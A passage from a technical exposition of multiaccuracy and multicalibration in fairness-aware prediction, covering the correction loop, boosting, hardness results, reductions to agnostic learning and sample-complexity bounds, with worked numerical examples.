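The added condition prevents overconfidence. If it holds exactly, E[c·p·p*] equals E[c·p²], because y averages p*(x) for each x. Expanding a square then gives

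0 ≤ E[c(p* − p)²] = E[c·p*²] − E[c·p²].

Since the averages on the group match as well, the predictions cannot vary more within the group than the true probabilities do. Multiaccuracy alone allows them to vary more. In S, the predictions 0.2 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09, but if the records contain only group and savings account, the true probabilities there are 0.4 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.01.

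Degree 2 can miss calibration errors. Suppose a third of a group has the prediction 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, while the corresponding outcome rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which sum to 0. Weighted by the prediction, they still sum to 0: 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.08. Only degree 3, which weights the errors by the square of the prediction, gives a nonzero total, 0.018.

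Low-degree conditions need less data than full multicalibration and are also less sensitive to small changes in the predictions. Gopalan and colleagues consider a population in which half the people certainly have the outcome and the other half certainly do not. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. Lowering the prediction by a tiny amount for everyone without the outcome and raising it by the same amount for the rest makes the calibration error jump from 0 to nearly 1/2, because everyone who receives the same prediction now has the same outcome. The degree-2 error can grow by at most three times the average change in the predictions. The same bound holds for smooth multicalibration, in which W contains every weight function that changes no faster than the prediction.

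### Quantiles, variances and linked predictions

A probability is the mean of an outcome that is 0 or 1, and the definitions carry over directly to the mean of any numerical outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay. They also extend to some other summaries, such as quantiles. For the 0.9 quantile, multicalibration requires that, in each group, 90 percent of the members whose prediction is v days stay at most v days.

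A variance predictor, however, cannot always be calibrated on every group. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Half of the population has the record 1 and always the outcome 1, and the other half has the record 2 and always the outcome 2. The true variance is 0 for both records, so calibration on each half requires predicting 0 for everyone. But the outcomes in the whole population have a variance of 1/4, so no variance predictor, not even the true one, is calibrated on both halves and the whole population.

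Noarov and Roth (2023) show in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild technical conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous property exactly when the property is elicitable, meaning that its true value minimizes the expected value of some loss function. The mean minimizes expected squared loss and the median minimizes expected absolute loss, but no loss function does this for the variance. This is because calibration pools people with the same prediction, so mixing distributions that share a value of the property must preserve that value.

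Predicting the variance along with the mean solves the problem in the example, because the predictions become (1, 0) and (2, 0) and calibration no longer mixes the two halves. Noarov and Roth prove that this works for similar pairs in general, such as a quantile and the average loss beyond it, a standard measure of financial risk. Lu and colleagues extend the idea to longer chains, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a hospital stay, where each property makes sense once the earlier ones are fixed. For a chain of k ≥ 2 properties, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(k+2), so adding a third property raises the exponent from 4 to 5.

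### Where the notions came from

Multiaccuracy is older than its name and did not originate in research on fairness. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that for every function g with values in [0,1] and every family F of tests there is a relatively simple function h with

|E[g(x)f(x)] − E[h(x)f(x)]| ≤ ε for every f in F.

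This is multiaccuracy when g is p*, h is p and F is C. They called the property indistinguishability and used it to derive known theorems about graphs and about problems that are hard to solve on average. They stressed that h may be wrong about many inputs. The tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues brought the idea to fairness under the name "multi-AE", where AE stands for "accuracy in expectation", and described their algorithm for it as a restatement of the earlier proof. Their new contribution was to require calibration within each group. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) later introduced the intermediate notion, which combines multiaccuracy with overall calibration, and showed that it is little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone.

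Michael Kearns, who had helped to define agnostic learning in 1994, and three co-authors also extended fairness requirements to rich classes of groups, independently of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) addresses cases such as a lender that approves all younger men and all older women but nobody else. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally large, men, women, the young and the old each have an approval rate of 50 percent, but no younger women or older men are approved. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 found that common fairness algorithms often satisfy their requirements for single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations.

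Kearns and his co-authors required equal approval rates or equal false positive rates across groups, a requirement that even the true probabilities may violate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equalizing the predictions would make them wrong. Multicalibration lets the predicted rates differ, but the company cannot predict the same high risk for every Ashkenazi customer if C contains a group of them whose risk is lower.

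## How a predictor is corrected group by group

In the example with groups S and T, the predictor was off by 0.2 in four places, and replacing each prediction with the outcome rate in its row corrected all four. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this kind of correction into an algorithm for any class of groups, including overlapping ones. The algorithm finds a group and a range of predictions where the average prediction and the outcome rate differ, shifts those predictions, and searches again. Each shift brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities p*, which limits the number of shifts no matter how complicated p* is.

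### The correction loop

The algorithm takes a tolerance α and a class C of groups, each containing at least a fraction γ of the population. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, usually about α. A cell consists of the members of one group whose current predictions lie in one interval.

```
start with any predictor p, for example p(x) = 1/2 for everyone
repeat
    for each group S in C and each interval I:
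        cell = members of S whose current prediction lies in I
        if the cell holds less than a fraction αλ of S, skip it
        δ = (outcome rate in cell) − (average prediction in cell)
        if |δ| > α:
            add δ to every prediction in the cell
            move predictions above 1 or below 0 back to that limit
until a full pass changes nothing
give everyone in an interval the average prediction of that interval
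return p
```

As before, the skipped cells contain at most a fraction α of each group. The last step leaves the predictor with at most 1/λ different values. This step moves each prediction by at most λ, so the final calibration error is at most α + λ.

With α = λ = 0.1, the loop makes four corrections in the example.

| Cell | Outcome rate | Shift | New prediction | Average squared loss afterwards |
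|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 0.16 |
| S at 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| S at 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| T at 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| T at 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The result depends on the starting point. If p starts at 0.5 for everyone, it is already multicalibrated, so the loop changes nothing and the loss stays at 0.25.

### Why the corrections come to an end

A cell is a group of people, so by the earlier identity for groups, correcting an error of δ in a cell of mass μ lowers the average squared loss by at least μδ². In the table, each cell holds a quarter of the population, so each correction lowers the loss by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The squared distance to p*, E[(p(x) − p*(x))²], falls by the same amount, because it differs from the loss only by the constant L(p*).

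This distance is at most 1 at the start and can never fall below 0. A cell that the loop corrects holds at least a fraction αλ of a group whose share is at least γ, so μ ≥ αλγ, and its error exceeds α. Each correction thus uses up more than αλγ × α² of the distance, and

number of corrections < 1/(α³λγ), or 1/(α⁴γ) when λ = α.

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this allows up to a million corrections. For multiaccuracy, the loop shifts whole groups instead of cells, so each correction gains more than α²γ and the limit is 10,000. Neither bound depends on the number of groups in C, although a larger class can slow each search for a violation.

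Roth analyses a variant that rounds all predictions to a grid with spacing α and always corrects the cell with the largest μδ². It stops once the values of μδ² in each group add up to at most α. If a group still exceeds this limit, its largest term is at least α²/2, because the sum has at most 1/α + 1 terms. Rounding the new prediction to the grid loses at most α²/4 of the gain. At least α²/4 remains, so there are fewer than 4/α² rounds. Without the grid, every correction could add a new predicted value, and the cells could become so small that progress slowed.

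When groups overlap, correcting the predictor on one group can make it miscalibrated on another. Suppose a third of the population belongs only to group A, a third to both A and B, and a third only to B. The outcome rates in these thirds are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the predictor starts at 0.5 for everyone. It is calibrated on B, but the rate in A is 0.7. Raising the predictions in A to 0.7 makes the prediction for the shared third, which was correct before, too high by 0.2, so B now needs a correction. The loop then returns the shared third to 0.5 and raises the rest of A to 0.9. Over these three corrections, the squared distance to p* falls from 0.053 to 0.027, 0.013 and finally 0. Because the distance falls with every correction, the loop can never return to an earlier predictor.

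### A predictor built from group tests

The predictor that the correction loop produces does not have to belong to a class fixed in advance. In the sepsis example, a loop that checks women and men as groups can start by predicting 0.5 for everyone and end by predicting 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men.

The final predictor consists of a starting value and a list of corrections, each with a group test, an interval and a shift δ. For a new person, the predictor goes through the list in order and adds δ whenever the person belongs to the group and their current prediction lies in the interval. If a circuit of size s can decide membership in each group, then a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)) can compute the predictor, where O hides a constant factor and the cost of the arithmetic. This bound doesn't depend on the size of C or the complexity of p*, so a multicalibrated predictor of limited size exists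 even if p* is far too complicated to compute.

The overhead is polynomial in 1/α and 1/γ but can be large. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the worst-case factor is again about a million. In general, we can't expect a predictor to take less computation than the group tests, even if it only has to be multiaccurate. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) derive this limit in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* from a result in cryptography about programs that imitate leaked information about a secret.

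### Checking cells that earlier answers created

So far, the loop has used exact outcome rates, but in practice it must estimate them from a sample. This causes little difficulty for multiaccuracy because the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data. The argument for finite classes therefore applies, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |C|. For multicalibration, however, the cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on rates estimated earlier from the same sample.

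Suppose every outcome is a fair coin toss, unrelated to the records, and C contains many arbitrary groups. In a small sample, some groups will by chance have a rate well above 1/2, and the loop will raise their predictions. People who belong to several of these groups may end up with predictions near 0.7. When the loop then checks everyone with a prediction near 0.7, it may find a matching rate in the sample, because the same chance outcomes led it to raise those predictions. Among new people with predictions near 0.7, the rate is still 1/2.

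Drawing a fresh sample for every correction prevents this, since the new outcomes had no influence on the choice of the cell, but it multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore reuse one sample through a procedure that satisfies differential privacy, a standard from research on confidential data which requires that replacing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any answer. The loop submits its average prediction for a cell. If this is close to the cell's rate in the sample, the procedure only confirms that it is close. Otherwise, it returns the rate with random noise added. The number of noisy rates is limited because each one triggers a correction, and the confirmations reveal very little about the sample. Since the final predictor hardly depends on any single record, it cannot closely fit chance variations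 in the sample, so what holds in the sample also holds approximately in the population.

With λ = α, the analysis requires on the order of log|C|/(α⁸γ²) examples if every correction uses fresh data, and log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) with the private procedure. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the requirement with the private procedure is about 3,000 times smaller, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

Roth shows that reuse can also be safe without added noise, given enough data. In his variant, a round is fully described by a group, an old value and a new value, which leaves about |C|/α² possibilities. With fewer than 4/α² rounds, the algorithm can produce at most

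(|C|/α²)^(4/α² + 1)

different predictors from a given starting point, whatever the data. This is a finite class, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of its size. For 1,000 groups and α = 0.1, the logarithm is about 4,600, compared with 6.9 for the groups alone. The price of reuse is thus a larger sample, but one sample is enough for all rounds.

### What the corrections do to accuracy

Every correction based on exact rates lowers the squared loss, so only the final averaging within intervals can leave the predictor less accurate than it was at the start. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more general result. Given any collection H of predictors, there is a predictor p that is α-multicalibrated on C and satisfies

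L(p) < min over h in H of L(h) + 6α.

This theorem gives an agnostic guarantee for H as well as multicalibration on C. A hospital with one existing model can let H contain only that model. Post-processing then increases the model's error by at most 6α.

The proof adds new groups to C. For each h in H and each interval, the people whose prediction from h lies in that interval form a group. Suppose for simplicity that p is perfectly calibrated on these groups and that h uses only one value in each interval. Consider the people to whom h gives v and p gives u. Their outcome rate is u, so replacing v by u lowers their average squared loss by (u − v)². Averaging over everyone gives

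L(h) − L(p) = E[(p(x) − h(x))²].

The more calibration changes the predictions, the more accurate they become. In the S and T example, every prediction moved by 0.2 and the loss fell by 0.2² = 0.04. With approximate calibration and intervals, the gain can fall short of this formula by up to 4α + λ, and ignoring very small cells can reduce it by up to another α. Setting λ = α makes the total 6α, as in the theorem.

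The bound is useful only when α is small. For α = 0.01 it permits an extra loss of 0.06, which is more than the gain in the example. Limiting the extra loss to 0.001 would require α to be about 0.00017, and the limit on the number of corrections grows as 1/α⁴.

Constraints that equalise error rates offer no comparable assurance, because the true probabilities may violate them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a condition called balance, which requires people who turn out to have the outcome to receive the same average prediction in every group. If the records in the example contain only the group and whether the person has a savings account, the corrected predictions are the true probabilities. Among people with the outcome, these predictions average (40 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.6)/100 = 0.52 in S and 1 in T. Any predictor that closes this gap must move away from p*, which calibration never requires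 and which raises the squared loss.

### The same loop as boosting

Boosting builds an accurate predictor from many crude ones, each only slightly better than a trivial guess. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, show that a version of the correction loop does this. Their algorithm, LSBoost, replaces the groups with a class H of real-valued functions, such as linear functions or regression trees. In each round, for each predicted value, it takes all the people who share that value and fits a function from H to their outcomes by least squares. It then rounds the fitted values to a grid and uses them as the new predictions.

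In the S and T example, one round with linear functions of group membership produces all four corrections. If no function in H has a squared value above B, LSBoost stops when a round lowers the loss by less than α/(2B), which happens after at most 2B/α rounds. For group indicators and α = 0.01, the limit is 200 rounds, compared with 40,000 in Roth's bound. But a round may need about 200 separate regressions, so the worst-case work is similar, and the tolerance is somewhat looser.

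When LSBoost stops, its predictor is multicalibrated. If some function h in H still correlated with the errors y − v among the people with prediction v, adding a suitable multiple of h to v would lower the loss on those people. Globus-Harris and colleagues assume that H is closed under rescaling and adding constants, so H would contain the improved function and the regression would have found an improvement at least as large. They also prove a converse, that if p is calibrated and some h in H predicts better than v among the people with prediction v, then p is not multicalibrated on H. A multicalibrated predictor thus does at least as well as every function in H at each predicted value separately, whereas agnostic learning compares losses only over the whole population.

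Whether the corrections reach p* depends on H. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that every predictor that is multicalibrated on H has the lowest possible squared loss exactly when H satisfies a weak learning condition. This condition requires that on every part of the population where p* beats the best constant prediction, some function in H also beats it, if only slightly. Linear functions of the bits fail this condition in the parity example, because none of them predicts parity better than the constant 1/2. LSBoost therefore leaves that constant unchanged, with a loss of 1/4, although p* has a loss of 0. If LSBoost starts instead from the misleading predictor in the same example, which assigns 1 to odd strings and 1/2 to even ones, one round makes the predictions perfect, because every string with a prediction of 1/2 has the outcome 0 and a constant function is enough to correct them.

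Ye and Li study where a general version of this procedure converges, and how fast, in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026). Each round adds a multiple of one function from an audit class to the predictor. Under their assumptions, the predictor's loss approaches the lowest loss achievable by adding a sum of audit functions to the starting predictor. For squared loss, the limit is the predictor of this form closest to p*. The limit is also multicalibrated on all these sums, which may form a much richer class than the audit class. For instance, sums of shallow decision trees can describe patterns that no single shallow tree can. A fixed list of groups yields only weighted sums of those groups.

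For squared loss, Ye and Li prove that each round multiplies the excess over the limiting loss by at most 1 − κ²/4. The number κ compares the audit function used in that round with the best available sum, and their theorem assumes that κ never falls below some fixed positive value. This geometric rate can be slow. If 100 equally large, disjoint groups all have errors of the same size and each round corrects one group, κ starts at 1/10, and the theorem guarantees a reduction of only 0.25 percent in the first round. A small κ also weakens the guarantee that holds when the algorithm stops. Once the largest measured violation falls below α, the error is at most 2α/κ for functions in the richer class whose average square is at most 1. For κ = 1/10, this bound is 20α.

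With limited data, the corrections can make the predictor somewhat less accurate, because estimated rates in small cells are noisy. In simulations by Ye and Li, using more groups and narrower intervals improved calibration but sometimes slightly raised the squared loss. Stopping early limited this increase. The best stopping point depended mainly on the total size of the steps rather than the size of each one, and it came later with more data. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests the predictor on data held out from the corrections, worked well across their settings.

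## What the guarantee costs in computation and data

Before each correction, the loop searches for a group on which the predictor is wrong, and checking every group in turn takes time proportional to |C|. A computer can check the 3.7 million conjunctions of four out of 50 attributes, but there are about 10 trillion conjunctions of ten. The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of |C|, which doubles from 15 to 30 between these two classes. For rich classes, the search is the main obstacle, and a faster search has to exploit some structure in C.

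### Finding a group by learning

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weak agnostic learner for the search. In the version of the definition that Casacuberta and colleagues use in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, an (α, β)-weak agnostic learner for C, with α ≥ β > 0, is an algorithm that takes random labelled examples. If some rule in C has a correlation of at least α with the labels, then with probability at least 0.99 the learner returns a rule h whose correlation exceeds β. (Here α is a correlation, not the tolerance it was in the correction loop.) The rule h need not belong to C, and if no rule in C reaches α, the learner may return anything. The guarantee holds for one known distribution of individuals, whatever the relation between their records and labels. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the learner must find a yes-or-no rule that is right more than 51 percent of the time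 whenever C contains one that is right at least 55 percent of the time.

To use such a learner on a predictor p, one replaces the outcomes with the residuals y − p(x). If p(x) = 0.8, the residual is 0.2 for a person with the outcome and −0.8 for a person without it. If the learner accepts only two labels, one can replace the residual with a random label z that is +1 with probability (1 + y − p(x))/2 and −1 otherwise, so that its average equals the residual. In this example, z is +1 with probability 0.6 for people with the outcome and 0.1 for people without it.

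In a group where 80 percent have the outcome, the share of +1 labels is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The new labels look like fair coin tosses there, because the predictor is right about the group. If only 60 percent have the outcome, the share is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and z averages −0.2, which is exactly the predictor's error. In general,

E[c(x)z] = E[c(x)(y − p(x))],

and multiaccuracy limits the right-hand side. A rule in C that violates multiaccuracy by α or more therefore has a correlation of at least α with the new labels (or its negative does), and the learner returns some h with a correlation above β.

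Since h may lie outside C, it may not describe any group that the loop was supposed to check. It still shows how to improve p. Adding βh to the predictions lowers the squared loss by

2β · E[h(x)(y − p(x))] − β² · E[h(x)²] ≥ 2β² − β² = β².

As in the correction loop, these gains must end. After at most 1/β² calls, the learner finds nothing more, and p is multiaccurate with error α.

Calibrated multiaccuracy takes O(1/β²) calls as well. Recalibrating over the whole population makes no calls, because it needs only the outcome rate at each predicted value. It also lowers the squared loss, apart from a small rounding error.

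Multicalibration takes more computation and data than multiaccuracy. The search must now cover each interval of predictions separately, which can be done by setting the residuals outside the interval to 0. A violation may then be confined to a very small cell. In the notation of the correction loop, a cell may have a mass of only αλγ and an error of α, and the theorem of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires a learner that detects correlations of α²λγ/2. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, that is 0.000005. With an error of τ under the size-weighted definition, Casacuberta and colleagues put the number of calls at O(1/(τ²β⁴)), and they attribute the increase to predicted values that few people receive. If τ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, multiaccuracy takes on the order of 10,000 calls and multicalibration 10 billion.

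### From a predictor back to a learner

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any method for finding a multicalibrated predictor must also solve a learning problem, because the predictor itself contains the solution. Casacuberta and colleagues give a short version of the argument that uses only multiaccuracy on C and calibration over the whole population, both with error τ.

Suppose some rule c in C has correlation α with the outcomes. Multiaccuracy says that c has nearly the same correlation with the predictions, so E[c(x)(2p(x) − 1)] is at least α − 2τ. As c(x) lies between −1 and 1, it follows that

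E[|2p(x) − 1|] ≥ α − 2τ.

The predictor therefore can't stay close to 1/2 for everyone. We can turn it into a rule that answers +1 when p(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 otherwise. If calibration were perfect, this rule would have a correlation of exactly |2v − 1| among people with the prediction v. A calibration error of τ lowers the correlation by at most 2τ on average, so the rule has a correlation of at least α − 4τ. If α = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the correlation is at least 0.06.

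A fast algorithm for multicalibration would thus be a fast algorithm for agnostic learning, and cryptography gives strong reasons to believe that none exists for some classes. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell the function from a random one. Let C contain the functions for all 128-bit keys, and let one of them determine the outcomes. Some rule in C is then perfect, so a weak agnostic learner would have to predict new outcomes better than chance. That is impossible for a random function, so the learner could be used to tell the two apart.

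The logarithm of |C| is about 89, so by the formula for finite classes about 73,000 examples are enough to identify a good rule with ε = δ = 0.05. But finding that rule may mean trying an enormous number of keys. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, for some constant t > 0, multicalibration takes time at least on the order of |C|^t in the worst case. This bound may not apply to a class with a convenient structure.

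Casacuberta and colleagues use pseudorandom functions to show that α limits the multiaccuracy error one can reach from an (α, β)-weak learner. An error of α is achievable but, in general, none below α/2 is. A small β only increases the number of calls to the learner, since boosting can still produce a rule whose correlation is within α + ε of the best in C. In their construction, each rule equals a pseudorandom function on one part of the population and gives that function's key, in an error-correcting code, on the rest. When a rule correlates strongly enough with the labels, the learner can decode the key. Just below that threshold, the labels on the part that encodes the key may be pure noise, and learning would require predicting a pseudorandom function.

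### Learning from repeated imitation

The reverse argument needs calibration. A single multiaccurate predictor may be useless for predicting outcomes, however one transforms its values, so it was unclear whether multiaccuracy was easier than agnostic learning. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is not. A multiaccuracy oracle is any procedure that returns a multiaccurate predictor for whatever labels it receives. An algorithm can learn agnostically by calling such an oracle repeatedly, with labels that depend on the earlier answers.

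Their guiding example shows both the difficulty and the way around it. Each record consists of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the outcome y is the last bit, x_n. Outcomes and predictions range from −1 to 1. The class C contains the symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how many bits are +1. The predictor p(x) = x_1 is perfectly multiaccurate, because exchanging the first and last bits leaves every symmetric function unchanged. But x_1 is independent of x_n, so the predictor's squared loss is 2, while predicting 0 for every record gives a loss of 1.

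The oracle could equally well answer with x_2, x_3 and so on, and each of these bits is equally uninformative. But the average of t such bits has a loss of only 1 + 1/t. With n = 100 and t = 10, the loss is 1.1, compared with 0.99 for the best symmetric function, which is the average of all 100 bits. Each answer has the same correlation with every symmetric function as y does, and so does the average of the answers. The rest of each answer is noise, which averaging reduces because it differs from one answer to the next.

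Averaging alone does not produce a rule that correlates with y, because every average of the other bits is independent of x_n. The algorithm must also get new information from the oracle, which it does by splitting the population according to the average of the earlier answers and requiring the next answer to be multiaccurate within each part.

With three bits, the best symmetric rule is the majority, which agrees with x_3 three quarters of the time and has a correlation of 1/2. Suppose the oracle first returns x_1. Among records with the same x_1, symmetric functions still can't distinguish x_2 from x_3, so x_2 is an acceptable second answer. The algorithm then splits the records by the average of x_1 and x_2. Within each part, x_1 + x_2 is constant, so the number of +1 bits determines x_3. Symmetric functions can now detect any departure from x_3, so the third answer must be x_3. The average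 of the three answers is positive exactly when most of the bits are +1, so its sign is the majority rule, which has the highest correlation in C.

The general proof borrows from online learning, the study of predictions made one after another. For any one record, the average of past answers predicts future answers almost as well as the best fixed number would, a classic property of a strategy called "follow the leader". Because each answer is multiaccurate within every part, replacing the answers by the real outcomes changes this comparison very little, both for the average and for any rule in C. Over all rounds, the averages therefore do about as well as the best rule in C. (ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, suggested the splitting step while the researchers were working on the proof.)

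The oracle accepts only the full population, so the algorithm cannot leave people out. Instead, it keeps the real labels inside the part of interest and gives everyone else labels drawn from the oracle's previous answer. Outside that part, the oracle therefore only has to match its previous answer. Averaging T answers cancels the errors outside, except for a remainder of at most about 1/T.

For a final error of ε, the algorithm runs about 1/ε² rounds, splits the population into about 1/ε parts in each round, and makes about 1/ε² calls for each part, for a total of O(1/ε⁵) calls to an oracle whose own error is of order ε². For ε = 0.1, that means roughly 100,000 calls at an accuracy of 0.01, before constant factors. In the other direction, O(1/ε²) calls to an agnostic learner, or about 100 for the same ε, produce a multiaccurate predictor. Casacuberta and colleagues also obtain multicalibration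 directly. If a request for multiaccuracy within every part counts as one call, this takes O(1/ε³) calls, compared with O(1/ε⁸) for a route that first builds an agnostic learner.

Multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy, multicalibration and agnostic learning are therefore equally hard, in the sense that an algorithm for any of them yields an algorithm for the others with only a polynomial increase in running time. This holds for every class and every known distribution of individuals. It also holds for statistical query algorithms, which use data only through estimated averages. The lower bounds for agnostic learning by such algorithms do not rest on cryptography, and they now apply to multiaccuracy too. However, the polynomial increase can include factors like 1/ε⁵. The equivalence also relies on calling an algorithm repeatedly, so it does not imply that a single predictor satisfying one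 of these guarantees satisfies the others.

### How many examples multicalibration needs

Polynomially equivalent problems can still need very different amounts of data. Agnostic learning takes on the order of 1/ε² examples for a fixed class. The original bound for multicalibration is log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance within each group and γ is the smallest group's share. To compare the two, one can use the ECE-style sum, which weights each group's error by its size. A group with a share below ε cannot have a weighted error above ε, so setting γ = ε is enough. If α = ε as well, the multicalibration bound becomes log|C|/ε^7.

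*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier results to this common measure and also gets 1/ε⁷ for the original algorithm. LSBoost needs about 1/ε¹⁰ examples, and several methods published from 2022 onwards need 1/ε⁴. The paper then shows that 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million examples, compared with 10,000 for agnostic learning and 100 trillion under the original bound.

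The lower bound holds only if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, although growth like a power of log(1/ε) is enough. If the number of groups stays fixed at k, 1/ε² examples suffice for small ε, because the groups divide the population into at most 2^k parts and a learner can predict the observed rate in each part. With ten groups there may be 1,024 parts, so this method beats the general rate only when ε is below about 0.001.

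### Where the additional factor comes from

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, which concerns a related problem, contains a simple calculation that explains the rate. Suppose a predictor uses m values. Rounding the true probabilities to these values moves them by up to about 1/m. With n examples, there are about n/m for each value, and an outcome rate estimated from that many examples is uncertain by about √(m/n). Increasing m reduces the rounding error but increases the sampling error. The two errors are equal, at n^(−1/3), when m = n^(1/3). An error of 0.01 therefore requires 100 values with 10,000 examples each, or a million examples in all.

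This reasoning explains why 1/ε³ examples are enough, but a learner might need fewer if it predicted fewer distinct values. Ordinary calibration allows this, since a constant prediction uses one value and needs only 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs groups that rule this out. The population has about 1/ε types of record in a fixed order, and the outcome probability rises in steps along that order. A small number of groups, built from intervals of the order, can approximate every division of the records into a lower and an upper part. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must be close to the true probability for nearly every type. Each type then needs about 1/ε² examples, so the 1/ε types together need about 1/ε³.

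The extra factor also depends on measuring error with ECE. Taking absolute values in the ECE-style sum is the same as choosing a sign for each predicted value that makes its term positive. In the earlier example, group S had an error of +20 people at the prediction 0.2 and −20 at 0.8. Weighting these errors by +1 and −1 and adding them gives 40, or 0.1 of the population. A predictor with m values allows 2^m sign patterns, and a small ECE means that the weighted error is small for all of them.

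Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show what this costs. To keep the weighted errors for any finite list of N bounded weightings below ε, a learner needs on the order of log(N)/ε² examples. For multicalibration the list contains a weighting for every group and every pattern of signs, so log N is about log|C| + m, with m about 1/ε. The requirement becomes

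(1/ε + log|C|)/ε².

With ε = 0.01 and a thousand groups, the groups contribute about 7 to the logarithm and the sign patterns contribute about 69. Measuring calibration with only a short list of weightings would bring the rate back to about 1/ε².

Penalizing large gaps more heavily does not make the problem easier. When ε bounds the average of the gaps raised to the power p, with p between 1 and 2, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* finds that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε^(3/p). Squaring the gaps lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.5, but a typical gap of 0.01 then corresponds to an ε of 0.0001, and (1/0.0001)^1.5 is a million, the same as (1/0.01)^3.

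Even the weaker calibrated multiaccuracy needs more examples than agnostic learning when ECE measures the calibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, consider the case where each record is a single number and the class contains only the function c(x) = x. For any method that outputs a fixed predictor from n examples, there is a distribution on which the larger of the multiaccuracy error and the ECE is at least of order n^(−2/5). Keeping both errors below ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 examples, or 100,000 for ε = 0.01.

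Either condition alone would need only 1/ε² examples. The two conflict because a low ECE calls for few predicted values, so that each has many examples, while multiaccuracy forces the predictions to vary with x. Calibrated multiaccuracy thus needs more data than multiaccuracy, but no more learner calls, up to constant factors. Gibbs and Tibshirani conclude that if the aim is a predictor that serves many loss functions at once, methods that go through calibrated multiaccuracy or multicalibration use more examples than necessary, because methods that aim directly at low loss can reach the agnostic rate.

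### Fixed predictions and very large classes

The methods that first achieved 1/ε³ return a randomized predictor, which draws a new prediction for each request, so two applicants with identical records may receive different scores. Drawing one prediction per record in advance and keeping it would give them the same score, but it can ruin calibration, as a small example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half of the population has a record whose outcome is always 0, and the other half has one whose outcome is always 1. A randomized predictor gives the first record 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and does the reverse for the second. Exactly a third of the people who receive 1/3 have outcome 1, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3, so the ECE is 0. Any fixed choice between the two values for each record has an ECE of at least 1/6.

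When every record is rare, fixing the randomized predictor's draws is harmless, because their effects average out over many records. When a record is very common, its outcome rate can be estimated directly. For ε = 0.01 and a million examples, records with a share between about one in a million and one in a hundred are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth handled these records with confidence intervals. The more often a record occurs in the sample, the narrower the range from which the randomized predictor may draw its prediction, so fixing the draws later changes less. The resulting predictor is deterministic and still needs only about 1/ε³ examples, whereas the best earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶.

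These algorithms go through C rule by rule, which is impossible for the large classes that make multicalibration attractive. Okoroafor studies a learner that can reach C only through empirical risk minimization (ERM), a procedure that takes weighted examples and returns the rule in C that fits them best. In the October 2026 result, this learner uses about d/ε³ examples and d/ε⁶ calls to the procedure, where d is the VC dimension of C. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷. With unlimited computation, 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples are enough. The table compares these rates for ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

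| Task | Rate | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic learning | d/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, unlimited computation | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 2 million | 101 million |
| Multicalibration through ERM | d/ε³ | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Swap multicalibration | d/ε³ | 100 million | 10 billion |

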